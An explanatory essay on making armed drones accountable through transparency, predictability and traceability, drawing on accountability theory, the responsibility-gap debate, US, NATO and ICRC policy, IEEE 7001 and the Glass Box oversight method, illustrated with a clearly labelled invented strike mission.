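# Designing military drones to be accountable to their operators through transparent behaviour

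## What it means for a drone to be accountable

A military drone is an aircraft that flies without a crew on board. Armed forces use drones to watch an area, guide artillery and attack. A person on the ground may fly one by radio or leave much of the flying to software. Software is now also used for targeting. It finds objects in the camera image, labels them, tracks them and, in some weapons, picks the one to strike. The operator is the person who directs or supervises the drone during a mission. The commander orders the mission and sets its limits. The developers write and train the software, usually long before the operator or commander sees it.

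The phrase "accountable drone" makes sense only as shorthand for a drone whose behaviour lets its operator supervise it in flight and lets others later question and judge the people who built it, sent it and approved its attacks. When a drone destroys the wrong thing or kills the wrong person, a person has to answer for it, because a drone cannot be tried or punished.

### What the human still decides

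How much people have to answer for when a drone acts depends partly on how much they decided. A news survey of military AI in Outlook India (2026) separates remotely piloted drones, AI-assisted systems and autonomous weapons. A person controls a remotely piloted drone and decides when it fires, even if software helps to steer it or labels objects on the screen. An AI-assisted drone analyses images, recommends a target or tracks one, but the operator decides whether to fire. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It compares sensor readings such as heat, shape or speed with a target profile, which is the set of characteristics that the software treats as marking a target.

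Military writers often describe the same range as a human "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". These phrases have no agreed legal meaning, and "on the loop" can mislead, because a weapon that chooses and attacks its own targets is still an autonomous weapon even if a supervisor is watching and can stop it. The Asser Institute's *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* places human-supervised weapons in that category. A drone that navigates by camera when jamming blocks its satellite signal is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, since it may still need a person to approve every target.

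Remotely piloted and assisted drones are in service in 2026. In June, Ukraine's defence ministry described new interceptor drones that carry out much of the chase against incoming attack drones themselves, once an operator has selected the target and ordered the engagement. There is less public evidence that autonomous weapons have been used. The evidence for the main recent case, a Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, comes from Ukrainian testimony and an examination of the wreckage, without public confirmation from Russia.

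### The invented mission

The following mission is invented. It supplies a common set of facts against which to try out each part of the design.

- A commander sends an armed drone to search an area of 6 km by 4 km for one type of air-defence vehicle.
- A clinic stands in the area. An exclusion zone of 500 m surrounds it, and the drone may not attack anything inside that zone.
- The operator must approve each attack.
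- During the mission the radio link between the drone and the operator fails for 40 seconds.
- The drone destroys a vehicle, which proves to be a farm machine.

The search area covers 24 square kilometres and the exclusion zone about 0.8 square kilometres, so the clinic rule protects roughly 3 per cent of the ground and does not protect a farmer on the rest. The approval rule makes this an assisted drone, but only if the software cannot attack an unapproved target during the 40 seconds when nobody can reach it. If it can, the drone is an autonomous weapon during that time. The facts given do not show whether approval came before the link failed, after it returned or not at all, or whether a careful person looking at the same picture would have mistaken the farm machine for a target.

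### Actors, forums and many hands

Deciding who must answer for a drone's actions requires a definition of accountability that does more than express approval. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but his definition also fits an army fairly well. For Bovens, the forum need not impose consequences, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. They can be formal, such as a disciplinary measure or a criminal penalty, or informal, such as a ruined reputation.

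In the invented mission, the operator is an actor who must explain to the commander why the attack went ahead. The commander is the forum for that explanation, but becomes an actor when answering to a superior officer or a court. Bovens describes middle managers in any chain of command this way. The developer is also an actor, answerable to the purchasing ministry for what the company knew about the software's errors. An investigator works on the forum's side, gathering the account and asking questions, often with no power to punish. The same is true of the ombudsmen and audit offices Bovens describes, which expose failures but usually leave enforcement to others. The drone is neither an actor nor a forum, and its behaviour is part of what the people have to explain.

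Forums differ in what they want to know. A court asks whether the attack was lawful, a professional body asks whether the engineers followed accepted practice, and a parliament may ask why the army bought the drone. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. He calls the reverse difficulty the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell who did what. This second problem is probably worse for drones. A forum can avoid it by holding to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, or any member it chooses. Bovens thinks it morally better to judge each person by his or her actual contribution. That is also the most demanding option, because the forum has to find out what each person did, and in a drone strike much of the communication between developer, commander and operator goes through software.

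Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an official or organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, the arrangement by which a forum can call an actor to account. People who speak of an accountable drone usually mean something like the virtue. A designer can build qualities into a drone that help the mechanism work, but the mechanism itself has to exist among people.

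### Transparency, explanation, predictability, traceability

Four of those qualities often go under one name, and a drone can have any of them without the others.

A system is transparent to a person if that person can find out what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. The mission drone is transparent to its operator if the screen shows that it is following a vehicle on the eastern track because the outline fits the target profile, and that it will descend for a closer look in 20 seconds. The same drone may be opaque to a judge. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, name designers, users and regulators as separate audiences, and ask for transparency to each in the way and to the extent that each needs. For example, a file of numerical settings might be enough for an engineer but useless to the operator.

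An explanation gives the reasons for only one decision or action, in a form suited to the person who receives it, such as "marked as an air-defence vehicle because of the tracked chassis and the raised frame at the rear". A faithful explanation names the factors that actually produced the decision. An explanation can also be wrong, and a fluent sentence about the chassis doesn't help if the software reacted to the shadow.

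Predictability is how well a person can foresee what the drone will do in a given situation, whether or not that person knows why. If a drone always breaks off its approach near a metal roof, an operator who has watched this happen forty times can plan around it, even if nobody, including the developer, can say what in the software causes it. A drone can also explain its decisions and still be unpredictable. Suppose it gives a correct and readable reason after every identification, but a little dust or a lower sun can change the identification. The operator understands each decision afterwards but cannot say beforehand which of two parked vehicles the drone will mark. For someone about to launch a weapon, this is arguably worse than having a drone whose behaviour is predictable but unexplained.

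*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) contrasts programs built from written rules, which a person can inspect and correct, with neural networks, which store what they have learned across many weighted connections. According to Matthias, a person can give a network test images and observe its answers, but cannot look up what it has or hasn't learned. Such tests help people predict the network's behaviour in situations that resemble the tests, but don't explain it. Most of today's methods for explaining networks were developed after the paper, so its term "black box" is too strong now that engineers can at least attempt such explanations.

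A drone is traceable if investigators can follow an outcome back through recorded data, software versions, orders and human choices. It could show its operator almost nothing in flight and still be traceable, provided they can later establish which version of the software marked the farm machine, what picture reached the operator and who set the target profile. A clear live display does not make a drone traceable if nobody records it.

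*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, which tries to turn the demand for more than nominal human control over weapons into practical components, likewise treats awareness, predictability and accountability as separate facets. The separation is useful because people in different roles have different needs. The commander most needs predictability, since the decision to launch comes before there is any behaviour to explain. The operator needs transparency to supervise the drone in motion, and the investigator, who starts work after the event, depends on traceability.

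None of these qualities amounts to accountability. Bovens makes this point about open government, where published information may inform a forum but does not oblige any particular body to examine it. The mission drone could keep a perfect event log, a time-stamped record of what it sensed, computed and did, and of what the operator saw and ordered. But if the air force files the log away and no one has a duty to open it, nobody has accounted for the strike on the farm machine, even though the strike is fully transparent.

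Even a forum with full powers can do little without evidence. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US defence institute for Asia-Pacific security, argues that AI systems can improve on human memory by recording the information considered and the options rejected. It adds that an audit trail does not absolve the commander. This seems right, but a drone records rejected options only if someone designed it to, and a list of options does not by itself faithfully explain the choice among them.

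### The duties a forum would apply

A court or military inquiry would take many of its questions about the farm machine from international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Distinction requires the parties to tell military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires the parties to take feasible steps to protect civilians.

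The destruction of the farm machine raises the question of distinction, but the mistake alone does not show that anyone broke the law. That depends largely on what the people involved knew and could have checked. Precaution covers those checks, the choice of a 500 m exclusion zone, and the choice of what the drone does when its link fails. Proportionality would matter even if the vehicle had been the intended target. An air-defence vehicle parked 520 m from the clinic would be outside the exclusion zone, but somebody would still have to weigh the likely harm to people nearby.

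Once a weapon chooses for itself, it becomes unclear who is accountable. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015), the lawyer Sebastian Wuschka held that the proportionality assessment can never be entrusted to an autonomous weapon, because it is not human. In a reply on the same blog, Rebecca Crootof argued that nobody needs to entrust it to the weapon, since the commander alone must make the assessment before deploying it. She argues that autonomous weapons are at present weapons, not commanders, so the legal standard of the "reasonable commander" applies only to the human decision to deploy them.

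That answer keeps the duty with a person but requires them to carry it out early. As Outlook India points out, someone who activates a weapon on a general target profile may not know which object it will attack, or when, and civilians can enter the area before it does. The approval rule in the invented mission lets a person assess the attack again, closer to when it happens. The value of this second assessment depends on what the operator can see and how long they have to decide.

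### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that the forum will always find a person it can fairly blame. Matthias assumes that responsibility requires control, which means that the person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual, and the operator answers for the results as long as the machine behaves as specified. Matthias then describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. When the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody blames the technician, and society absorbs the loss.

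In Matthias's second version, the vehicle steers itself and learns from the terrain it has crossed. When it falls into a hole, the technician has given no command, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the experience that led to the fall came after landing. Nobody has enough control over the machine to take responsibility for what it does. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap.

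The drone's 40 seconds of lost contact are a little like the rover's signal delay, but someone decided in advance what the drone may do in that time. The argument about learning is also weaker if the developer freezes the software before the mission, because the drone then flies with the version that was tested. And a society can share the cost of a lost rover, but it cannot share a wrongful death in the same way.

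Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who should be tried for the crime. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, and in any case a system that learns and decides for itself will do things they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander ordered the deployment, but that order did not determine what the weapon chose. The machine could be punished only if it could suffer in a way that people find morally compelling. Sparrow argues that fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, so such weapons are unfair either to their victims or to the officer who is blamed for the deaths.

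Sparrow limits this conclusion to weapons more autonomous than those of his day. He allows that using a somewhat unpredictable weapon may resemble firing long-range artillery, where shells go astray and the officer who accepted that risk remains responsible. He also grants that requiring human approval of each attack avoids the problem for a time, but he expects the pace of combat and the vulnerability of radio links to force the human out of the decision. He adds that a pilot who fires based on an AI's picture of the scene is relying on decisions that someone else, or nobody, must answer for. That last remark applies to the mission as it stands, because the operator's approval is only as reliable as the label on the screen.

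The usual reply is that someone always decides to deploy the weapon. *The Start Button Problem (2025)* argues, against Matthias and Sparrow, that the commander could have left the weapon switched off, and that anyone who activates a system that works by itself can foresee that it may err. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) argues that politicians and commanders who knew, or should have known, that the weapon was unpredictable are morally responsible for unjust harm, though a gap in the law may remain. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, finds that in almost every case one or more people are plainly responsible for the deployment and its results.

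Other writers spread responsibility more widely. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, spreads it across the military chain of command. According to *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), most errors are likely to be series of linked human and machine failures, and accountability should cover the whole system of people and equipment.

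These replies establish that a forum has somebody to question, but it is less clear whether they meet Sparrow's complaint about fairness. Every commander can foresee that a drone may make some mistake, and if that is enough for blame, the commander is to blame for every mistake the software makes. If blame requires more specific foresight, it depends on what the commander knew about how this drone performs over this kind of ground. A commander who had test results showing that the software confuses farm machinery with air-defence vehicles, and who sent it over farmland anyway, has a specific decision to answer for. If the developer withheld those results, or the ministry never asked for the tests, the forum should question them.

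## From law and policy to requirements that can be checked

A forum can fairly blame a ministry for never asking for tests, or a developer for withholding results, only if someone had defined their obligations beforehand. Governments and international bodies have published many principles for military AI, but most offer designers general guidance without specifying anything an inspector could check. A requirement is a condition on the behaviour of the drone or operator that an observer can check. For example, "The screen marks the vehicle that the drone is following" is a requirement because anyone standing behind the operator can see whether it is true, whereas "The drone must be understandable" is too vague to check.

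### What official texts ask of a designer

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, applies to armed drones, including remotely flown ones, but not to unarmed ones. Its central rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 revision kept this phrase from the 2012 original and again did not clarify it. The US government had defended the flexible wording in 2018, arguing that the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. That is probably true, but it means that no inspector can determine from this wording that a particular drone fails to comply.

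The directive's rules on the operator's interface come closer to requirements that can be checked. Trained operators must find the interface readily understandable, which it can achieve, for example, by clearly indicating which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The mission drone's screen would have to show the operator that the software is tracking and that the attack is waiting for approval. The Department of Defense's earlier *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already required an understandable interface, but did not include the example about who does what.

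A larger change in 2023 was a clause calling for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), of the Washington think tank CNAS, pointed out that this clause was new and connected it with the rise of deep learning, which often produces software that people struggle to explain. The clause requires that personnel be able to explain the technology, so a drone that generates no explanations might pass if an engineer on the staff can account for its behaviour, and a drone that generates fluent ones might fail if nobody can. Designers must provide only an "appropriate" degree of these qualities, in proportion to the possible consequences of an unintended attack. The directive also does not make clear who the relevant personnel are, so they could include the operator, or only a test engineer who never meets the operator.

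The directive also repeats the department's ethical principles for AI, including one called "Traceable". Under this principle, personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers made it and how units use it, with the help of auditable methods, data sources and documentation. This would help an investigator find out how the developers built the target profile that matched a farm machine. The principle does not require a record that leads from the camera image through the operator's approval to the release of the weapon, which is what traceability would mean in a review of one strike.

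One passage of the directive is nearly a requirement as written. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that fit the intentions of the commander and operator, and if it cannot, it must break off or obtain further input from the operator. The drone cannot obtain input during the 40 seconds without a radio link, so if it can no longer stay within its limits during that time, it must break off. A test team can check this by cutting the link in a trial.

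Elsewhere, the directive instructs the under secretary for research and engineering and the chief digital and AI officer to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the ethical principles into practice. The Department of Defense thus acknowledges that the principles are not yet requirements. A more recent Pentagon rule shows what such a requirement might look like. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams that use AI to write or test software have had to keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they used since 8 September 2026. An auditor can check whether that record exists. But the rule covers how programmers use AI tools, so even a complete record would reveal little about how the finished drone behaves in flight.

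Some of the directive's 2023 wording may no longer be in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defence secretary, whom the administration now calls the Secretary of War, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The US privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September. It is unclear whether the department met it.

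*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. Under the revised doctrine, a human initiates actions in current systems, but AI is expected to initiate them in some future systems while a human monitors. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human always remains in the loop for critical operational decisions. If practice does follow the revised doctrine, designers will lose the easiest thing to check, a recorded human approval before each attack, and will have to write requirements for human monitoring, which is much harder to observe.

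NATO's members adopted their own principles in 2021 as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. The principle on explainability and traceability commits them to AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", with review and validation by NATO or the member state. Like the American text, it has no scale for measuring "appropriately". Some commentators think the appropriate level of understanding could be zero for certain algorithms. The wording may permit that reading, but a principle that a completely opaque targeting system could satisfy would do little to ensure explainability.

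The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for humanitarian law, wants stricter limits. Since 2021 it has recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the kinds of target and on the area, duration and scale of use, together with human supervision and the ability to intervene in time. Designers can turn the limits on area and duration into numerical requirements. To do the same with the ban on unpredictable weapons, someone must also specify how often a weapon may surprise its user, and over what range of conditions.

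At the UN, states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2019 they endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility throughout a weapon's life, since accountability cannot pass to machines. The principle therefore covers the developer who trained the software as well as the operator who used it. In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Australia proposed a ban on weapons whose autonomous functions are designed for attacks that would not be the responsibility of the human command. This is a weak rule for designers because it depends on the purpose of the design, and hardly any developer would write down a prohibited purpose.

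A News reported that in November 2026 the parties to the convention gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The mandate does not settle whether the instrument will bind states.

### Would a traceable drone be predictable to the enemy?

Some defence scholars object that an army would harm itself by applying these principles strictly, because traceability conflicts with military effectiveness. They argue that if everyone can observe all the parameters of a learning system, everyone can trace its outputs to its inputs, and the enemy can predict what it will do next. In their view, a weapon is more effective when the enemy cannot predict its moves, and more effective still when it deceives the enemy by lawful means.

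The same scholars worry that attackers could steal the analyses engineers produce to explain a network. Many defences against manipulated sensor inputs work only as long as attackers do not know about them, and the stolen analyses would help attackers, so it would be safer never to produce them. The scholars also argue that explainable software tends to be less accurate, and that accuracy matters more because it determines who is killed, while an explanation only helps people understand an error afterwards.

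An army could limit transparency to the operator and the investigator and withhold it from the enemy. American and NATO principles already take this form, since neither set includes a promise to disclose anything to the public.

The reply works well for the mission drone's records, because traceability concerns what the drone has already done. If the air force keeps the log and the engineers' analyses on its own computers, an investigator can later reconstruct the attack on the farm machine, and the enemy learns nothing from this about tomorrow's flight. Traceability would make the drone predictable to the enemy only if the enemy had the record or the software.

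Drones crash, so the enemy will sometimes have the software. Examiners have already learned about the Russian weapon used in Zaporizhzhia from its wreckage. But leaving the trained network unexplained gives little protection, because the network is on board either way, and a capable adversary could feed it pictures of vehicles and observe which ones it marks. The designers can at least keep the explanatory tools on the ground and encrypt the log.

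Secrecy helps least with conduct that anyone can see. An enemy who watches several missions may notice that the drone never attacks within 500 m of the clinic, and may park an air-defence vehicle there, however few people are allowed to read the documents. This risk comes from the decision to spare the clinic. Crewed aircraft following the same rule would reveal the same pattern, and so would a drone whose software was completely opaque.

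Another version of the objection is that an autonomous weapon should be somewhat unpredictable even to its own side, so that it can improvise. Limiting transparency to the operator does not answer this, because the operator is the one who needs to foresee what the drone will do. A designer might let the drone improvise its route but not its choice of target. An army that wants more unpredictability than that has to accept that its commanders will know less about what they are ordering.

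The argument from accuracy undervalues explanation as a way to prevent repeated mistakes. The drone that destroyed the farm machine may fly again the next morning with the same software. Finding out why the software marked the machine could prevent a similar strike, which is as real a benefit as a better hit rate. How much accuracy an explainable design loses has to be measured, and may differ between methods.

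Limiting transparency to "relevant personnel" meets most of the military objection, but it lets whoever defines that term decide who can judge a strike. An air force that counts only its own engineers excludes the enemy, but also the court, the parliamentary committee and the farmer's family. A secrecy requirement therefore needs a second requirement that, for each body supposed to judge a strike, the ministry names at least one cleared person who may open the complete record. An outsider can check whether such a person exists without learning anything about the drone.

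### Grading transparency by audience

IEEE 7001, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers on the transparency of autonomous systems, lets designers specify how much transparency each audience should get. It distinguishes five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, investigators of incidents and accidents, and lawyers or other expert advisers in legal proceedings. For each group it defines levels from 0, which means no transparency, to 5. A buyer or designer can choose a target level for each group before the work begins, and an assessor can grade the finished system against it. The standard does not prescribe levels for particular kinds of machine.

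For users, the lower levels concern documentation and training material. At level 3, the user can ask the system why it has just done something and get a short answer. At level 4, the user can ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation. Level 5 adds a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs. For investigators, the levels concern recording. Broadly, the lower levels record events, and the higher ones move towards also recording the system's decisions and the reasons for them.

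With level 3, the operator of the mission drone could ask why it marked this vehicle, but only after the marking. To plan for trouble, the operator needs level 4, which allows questions like "What will you do if the link fails now?" before the link fails. An investigator who arrives a week later needs the recorded reasons rather than live answers. The buyer could specify level 4 for the operator, a high level for the investigator and a low one for bystanders, which would turn the idea of a limited audience into contract terms.

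Meeting a transparency level shows that a function exists, but its answers may still be wrong. A test team would have to compare them with the drone's behaviour, for example by asking what it will do if the link fails and then cutting the link. Even if the answer and the behaviour agree in all 50 trials, the drone could still depart from its stated plan in almost 6 per cent of cases, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. That figure assumes that the trials resemble the mission, including its dust, low sun and farm machinery.

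### The oversight framework and its gaps

A graded standard starts with the machine and measures how much of it each person can see. Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2021), in *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*, instead start with a value, such as lawfulness or accountability, and work down to things that somebody can observe. They developed this version of their procedure, the Glass Box method, to fix a weakness they saw in existing military oversight.

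They find the weakness with a grid called the comprehensive human oversight framework. Its columns are the periods before, during and after the use of a weapon, and its rows are three kinds of control. In the technical row, control is a feedback loop in which a device compares its output with its goal and reduces the difference. In the socio-technical row, control is one agent's power to influence what another does, as a commander influences a crew. In the governance row, institutions supervise the agents.

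When Verdiesen and colleagues place an autonomous weapon in this grid, two of the nine cells are empty, both in the middle column. Their study of the literature found no institution that oversees the weapon while it is in use. The commander also loses the ongoing control they would normally have, because the weapon chooses its own means of reaching the goal. The mission drone lacks institutional oversight for the whole flight, unless somebody outside the unit is following it, and lacks the commander's control mainly during the 40 seconds of lost contact.

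Verdiesen's doctoral thesis, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), which the Royal Netherlands Army supported, explains why the framework uses the concept of oversight rather than "meaningful human control", the more common demand in the debate. Disciplines differ in what they mean by control. Engineers and soldiers usually mean the capacity to cause or prevent an outcome directly, and Verdiesen argues that nobody has that capacity once an autonomous weapon is on its way. The thesis also finds no consistent, usable concept of meaningful human control in the literature on these weapons.

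The argument about capacity is too general, because some autonomous weapons have a supervisor who can stop them, and the operator of the mission drone can withhold approval whenever the link works. Replacing the word "control" with "oversight" is also risky, since an army may find oversight easier to promise. The thesis itself cites a warning that a human who keeps only a limited oversight role could gradually lose any part in the decision. Oversight has the advantage of covering institutions, which discussions of the operator's control tend to leave out.

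### From values to observations

The Glass Box method has an interpretation stage, in which people turn values into requirements, and an observation stage, in which they check the requirements.

Interpretation starts with a value, which is too abstract to check. The people involved translate it into norms, which prescribe or forbid something, and then make each norm more concrete until they reach requirements that someone can test by observing the system's inputs and outputs. Verdiesen and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the deployment to take part, ideally with legal advice and with the operators whose work the norms will constrain. The norms bind the operators as well as the drone, so the requirements can include a pre-flight safety check or a human review of the collected images as well as a maximum altitude.

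The "counts as" relation links the levels. In a given context, fulfilling the concrete norm counts as fulfilling the more abstract one above it. The chain for the clinic might run as follows.

- The value is the protection of medical care in war.
- The norm is that the drone must not attack anything in the exclusion zone.
- The requirement is that every recorded weapon impact lies more than 500 m from the clinic's position on the map.

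If *r* is the requirement, *n* the norm, *v* the value and *c* the context, then in *c* the truth of *r* counts as fulfilling *n*, and fulfilling *n* counts as respecting *v*. An observer only has to establish whether *r* is true. If it is, *n* counts as fulfilled and *v* as respected. If a norm needs several requirements, all of them have to be true.

Whether a norm protects the value behind it depends on the context, *c*. In the invented mission, staying 500 m away may be a good stand-in for protecting the clinic, but not if the staff have moved the patients to tents on the far side of the village, or if the drone carries a heavier warhead. The method therefore requires people to draw up norms again for each new context. Verdiesen and colleagues regard this as a form of oversight, because the organisation has to think about each deployment before it begins. People in a busy headquarters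 will be strongly tempted to reuse last month's list. A designer could guard against this by also requiring a named officer to confirm the context on the day of the flight.

In the observation stage, each requirement gets one or more tests. Some are simple yes-or-no checks and others need statistical analysis. A computer can flag a drone that leaves its planned path, while a person may have to look through the images. Thorough checks take time and can hold up operations, so Verdiesen and colleagues allow an organisation to relax the less crucial ones and run them at random intervals. This makes violations easier to miss. If inspectors check one flight in ten at random, and a drone breaks a rule on five flights, the chance that they miss all five is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. That may be acceptable for a paperwork rule, but hardly for weapon impacts near a clinic, which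 are few enough to check every time.

The result either confirms that drone and crew met every requirement or lists the violations with the evidence for each. A violation should lead to a review in which a forum holds the people involved to account, and the findings should change the norms for the next deployment. A list of violations, like an event log, achieves little unless some forum has a duty to examine it, so the claim by Verdiesen and colleagues that the method "ensures accountability" overstates what it does.

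### Where the values come from

The 2021 version of the method left out the step of asking people what they valued, because its norms came from rules that the Dutch Ministry of Defence already used, such as rules of engagement. The researchers acknowledged this and said they were setting up an expert panel to fill the gap.

Verdiesen took up the missing step in the thesis and found little empirical research on how the public and the military regard responsibility for autonomous weapons. The empirical part of the thesis combines expert interviews with a value deliberation about a scenario with several options. Verdiesen ran a pilot, collected the answers by questionnaire and validated the results with another questionnaire.

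Starting from a concrete scenario is sensible, because almost everyone endorses "accountability" or "human dignity" in the abstract, and people disagree only when one option protects the crew and another protects the farmer. Deliberation can reveal such conflicts before the designers write the requirements. It does not entitle the ministry to adopt whatever the participants prefer, since distinction, proportionality and precaution bind the armed forces regardless of the panel's views. The people who live in the search area are also unlikely to be on the panel.

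### The surveillance drone as a Petri net

To show that the method can work in practice, Verdiesen and colleagues modelled the mission of an unarmed surveillance drone that flies without contact with its crew. The drone has to stay within its area of operation, keep out of a restricted zone and avoid a place where the enemy is using electronic warfare to jam or deceive its signals. They based the procedure on conversations with experts at the Dutch ministry and on an American military handbook for drones.

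The model is a coloured Petri net, a formal diagram of a process made up of places, transitions and tokens. A place stands for a condition, such as "map available", and a token in that place means the condition holds. A transition stands for a step, which can occur only if every place leading into it holds a token. The step then removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places that follow. In a coloured net, the tokens also carry data, such as which mission they belong to.

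Before the flight, the net checks for a map and for suitable weather, because the camera will not record in bad weather. If the map is missing, the process loops back to the step for requesting one, and if the weather is bad, the crew plans the mission again. The net then checks the criteria for the area of operation, the restricted zone and the electronic threat. If the boundaries of the area are unknown, for example, the process returns to the step for requesting them. The system calculates a flight path and starts the approval process only when all criteria are met. A refusal stops the mission until someone has dealt with the reason for it. After approval, the crew requests a drone and flies the mission, and the drone goes back to the pool.

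After the flight, people manually check it against the same three criteria and, in parallel, against the planned path. A debriefing report records both compliance and violations and serves as evidence for the later review.

The net is good at enforcing the order of steps. The simulated mission cannot reach take-off without passing through approval, and a planner can see on the diagram where a step would be missing. Verdiesen and colleagues call it a toy example and say that experts still had to evaluate it. It simulates the paperwork around a flight, but the work included no actual flights and did not measure whether crews would detect more violations than they do now. A token in the place "approved" also looks the same whether the commander studied the plan for an hour or signed it without reading it.

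### Why the software stays closed

Verdiesen and colleagues treat the drone's software as a closed box and check only how the drone behaves. Manufacturers often keep their software secret, so a method that depended on seeing it would fail for many drones. The people who have to follow the checks, such as commanders and auditors, also often lack the training to understand the software. A method that looks only at behaviour works with any kind of software, so an army can keep its procedure when it changes supplier.

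These are good practical reasons, and the closed box may also improve security, because the checks produce no analysis of the network that an enemy could steal. But the method cannot show why the drone acted as it did. For example, the error looks the same from outside whether the software marked the farm machine because of its tracks or because of the shadow. In the first case the developers may need to change the target profile, and in the second they probably need different training images.

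Good results can mislead in the same way. A drone may identify thirty vehicles correctly because all thirty stood on sand. The observer's record of thirty successes would not show that the drone might misidentify a vehicle in a green field. Repeated observation can reveal this weakness, but only after the drone has flown over green fields, and on an armed mission someone could already have been killed by then.

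A more immediate problem is that the flight record may be wrong. The check after the flight compares the drone's path with the restricted zone, and the path probably comes from the drone's own navigation system. If the enemy deceives that system with false satellite signals, the drone may cross the zone while its record shows that it stayed outside. This is plausible because the scenario includes an electronic warfare threat. A designer could require a second source for the position, such as a comparison of the camera images with a map, and treat any large difference between the two positions as a violation in itself.

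The method assumes no contact during the flight, so nobody can notice a violation as it happens or step in. Because observation comes after landing, the empty cells in the middle column of the grid remain partly empty. Verdiesen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but they allow for norms on behaviour in flight where contact exists, and the mission drone is in contact for most of its flight. The cell for ongoing control could then be filled except during the 40 seconds without contact. For those seconds, the crew needs a rule set in advance as part of the working agreement on which decisions the drone may take.

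### The invented mission as a list of checks

The method works best on rules like the clinic's exclusion zone, but even this requirement has to be more precise than the order. "Within 500 m of the clinic" could be measured from the middle of the building or from its outer wall, so the commander has to choose. Measurements are also inexact. If the map places the clinic to within 10 m and the drone's record places an impact to within 15 m, a recorded distance of 510 m could mean a true distance of 485 m. To be sure that the drone kept to the rule, the check has to require a recorded distance of at least 525 m. Two inspectors working independently should then reach the same yes-or-no answer.

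The same procedure yields checks for other parts of the mission, though a "yes" settles less and less as the values become more demanding.

| Value | Requirement | When someone checks it | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the clinic | Every recorded impact is at least 525 m from the clinic's chosen reference point | After the flight | Whether the patients are still where the map puts them |
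| Human approval | The operator approved that vehicle before the weapon release, and the link was working at the time of release | After the flight, from the event log | Whether the operator had the time and the information to doubt the label |
| Informed command | The commander signed for the test results on farmland | Before the flight | Whether the commander understood them |
| Distinction | The destroyed object belongs to the ordered type | After the strike, from images or on the ground | Whether the people involved took the care that the law demands |
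| Proportionality | A named person recorded the expected civilian harm and the expected military advantage | Before approval | Whether the harm was excessive |

Without the row on distinction, the strike on the farm machine might pass every check. The machine may have been in the search area and well away from the clinic, and the operator may have approved the attack over a working link. The method finds violations only of requirements that someone has written down. With the row included, the strike fails that check and is reviewed, as it should be.

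Hitting the right type of object is not quite the same as respecting the principle of distinction. An operator who approves every label without looking will sometimes destroy a real air-defence vehicle, but has still been careless. A mistake alone does not prove a breach of the law either, so a failed check is a good reason to open an inquiry but does not settle whether the law was broken.

Proportionality is harder to turn into a requirement that can be checked. Before the attack, a person has to estimate the civilian harm and the military advantage from the information available, then weigh the two without a common unit, such as a number of possible deaths against the loss of an enemy radar for a week. Destroying an air-defence vehicle that is about to shoot down a transport aircraft may justify a risk to bystanders that would be plainly excessive if the vehicle were broken down and abandoned.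 In both cases the drone hits the same type of vehicle in the same place, so no check on the drone's observable behaviour can tell them apart.

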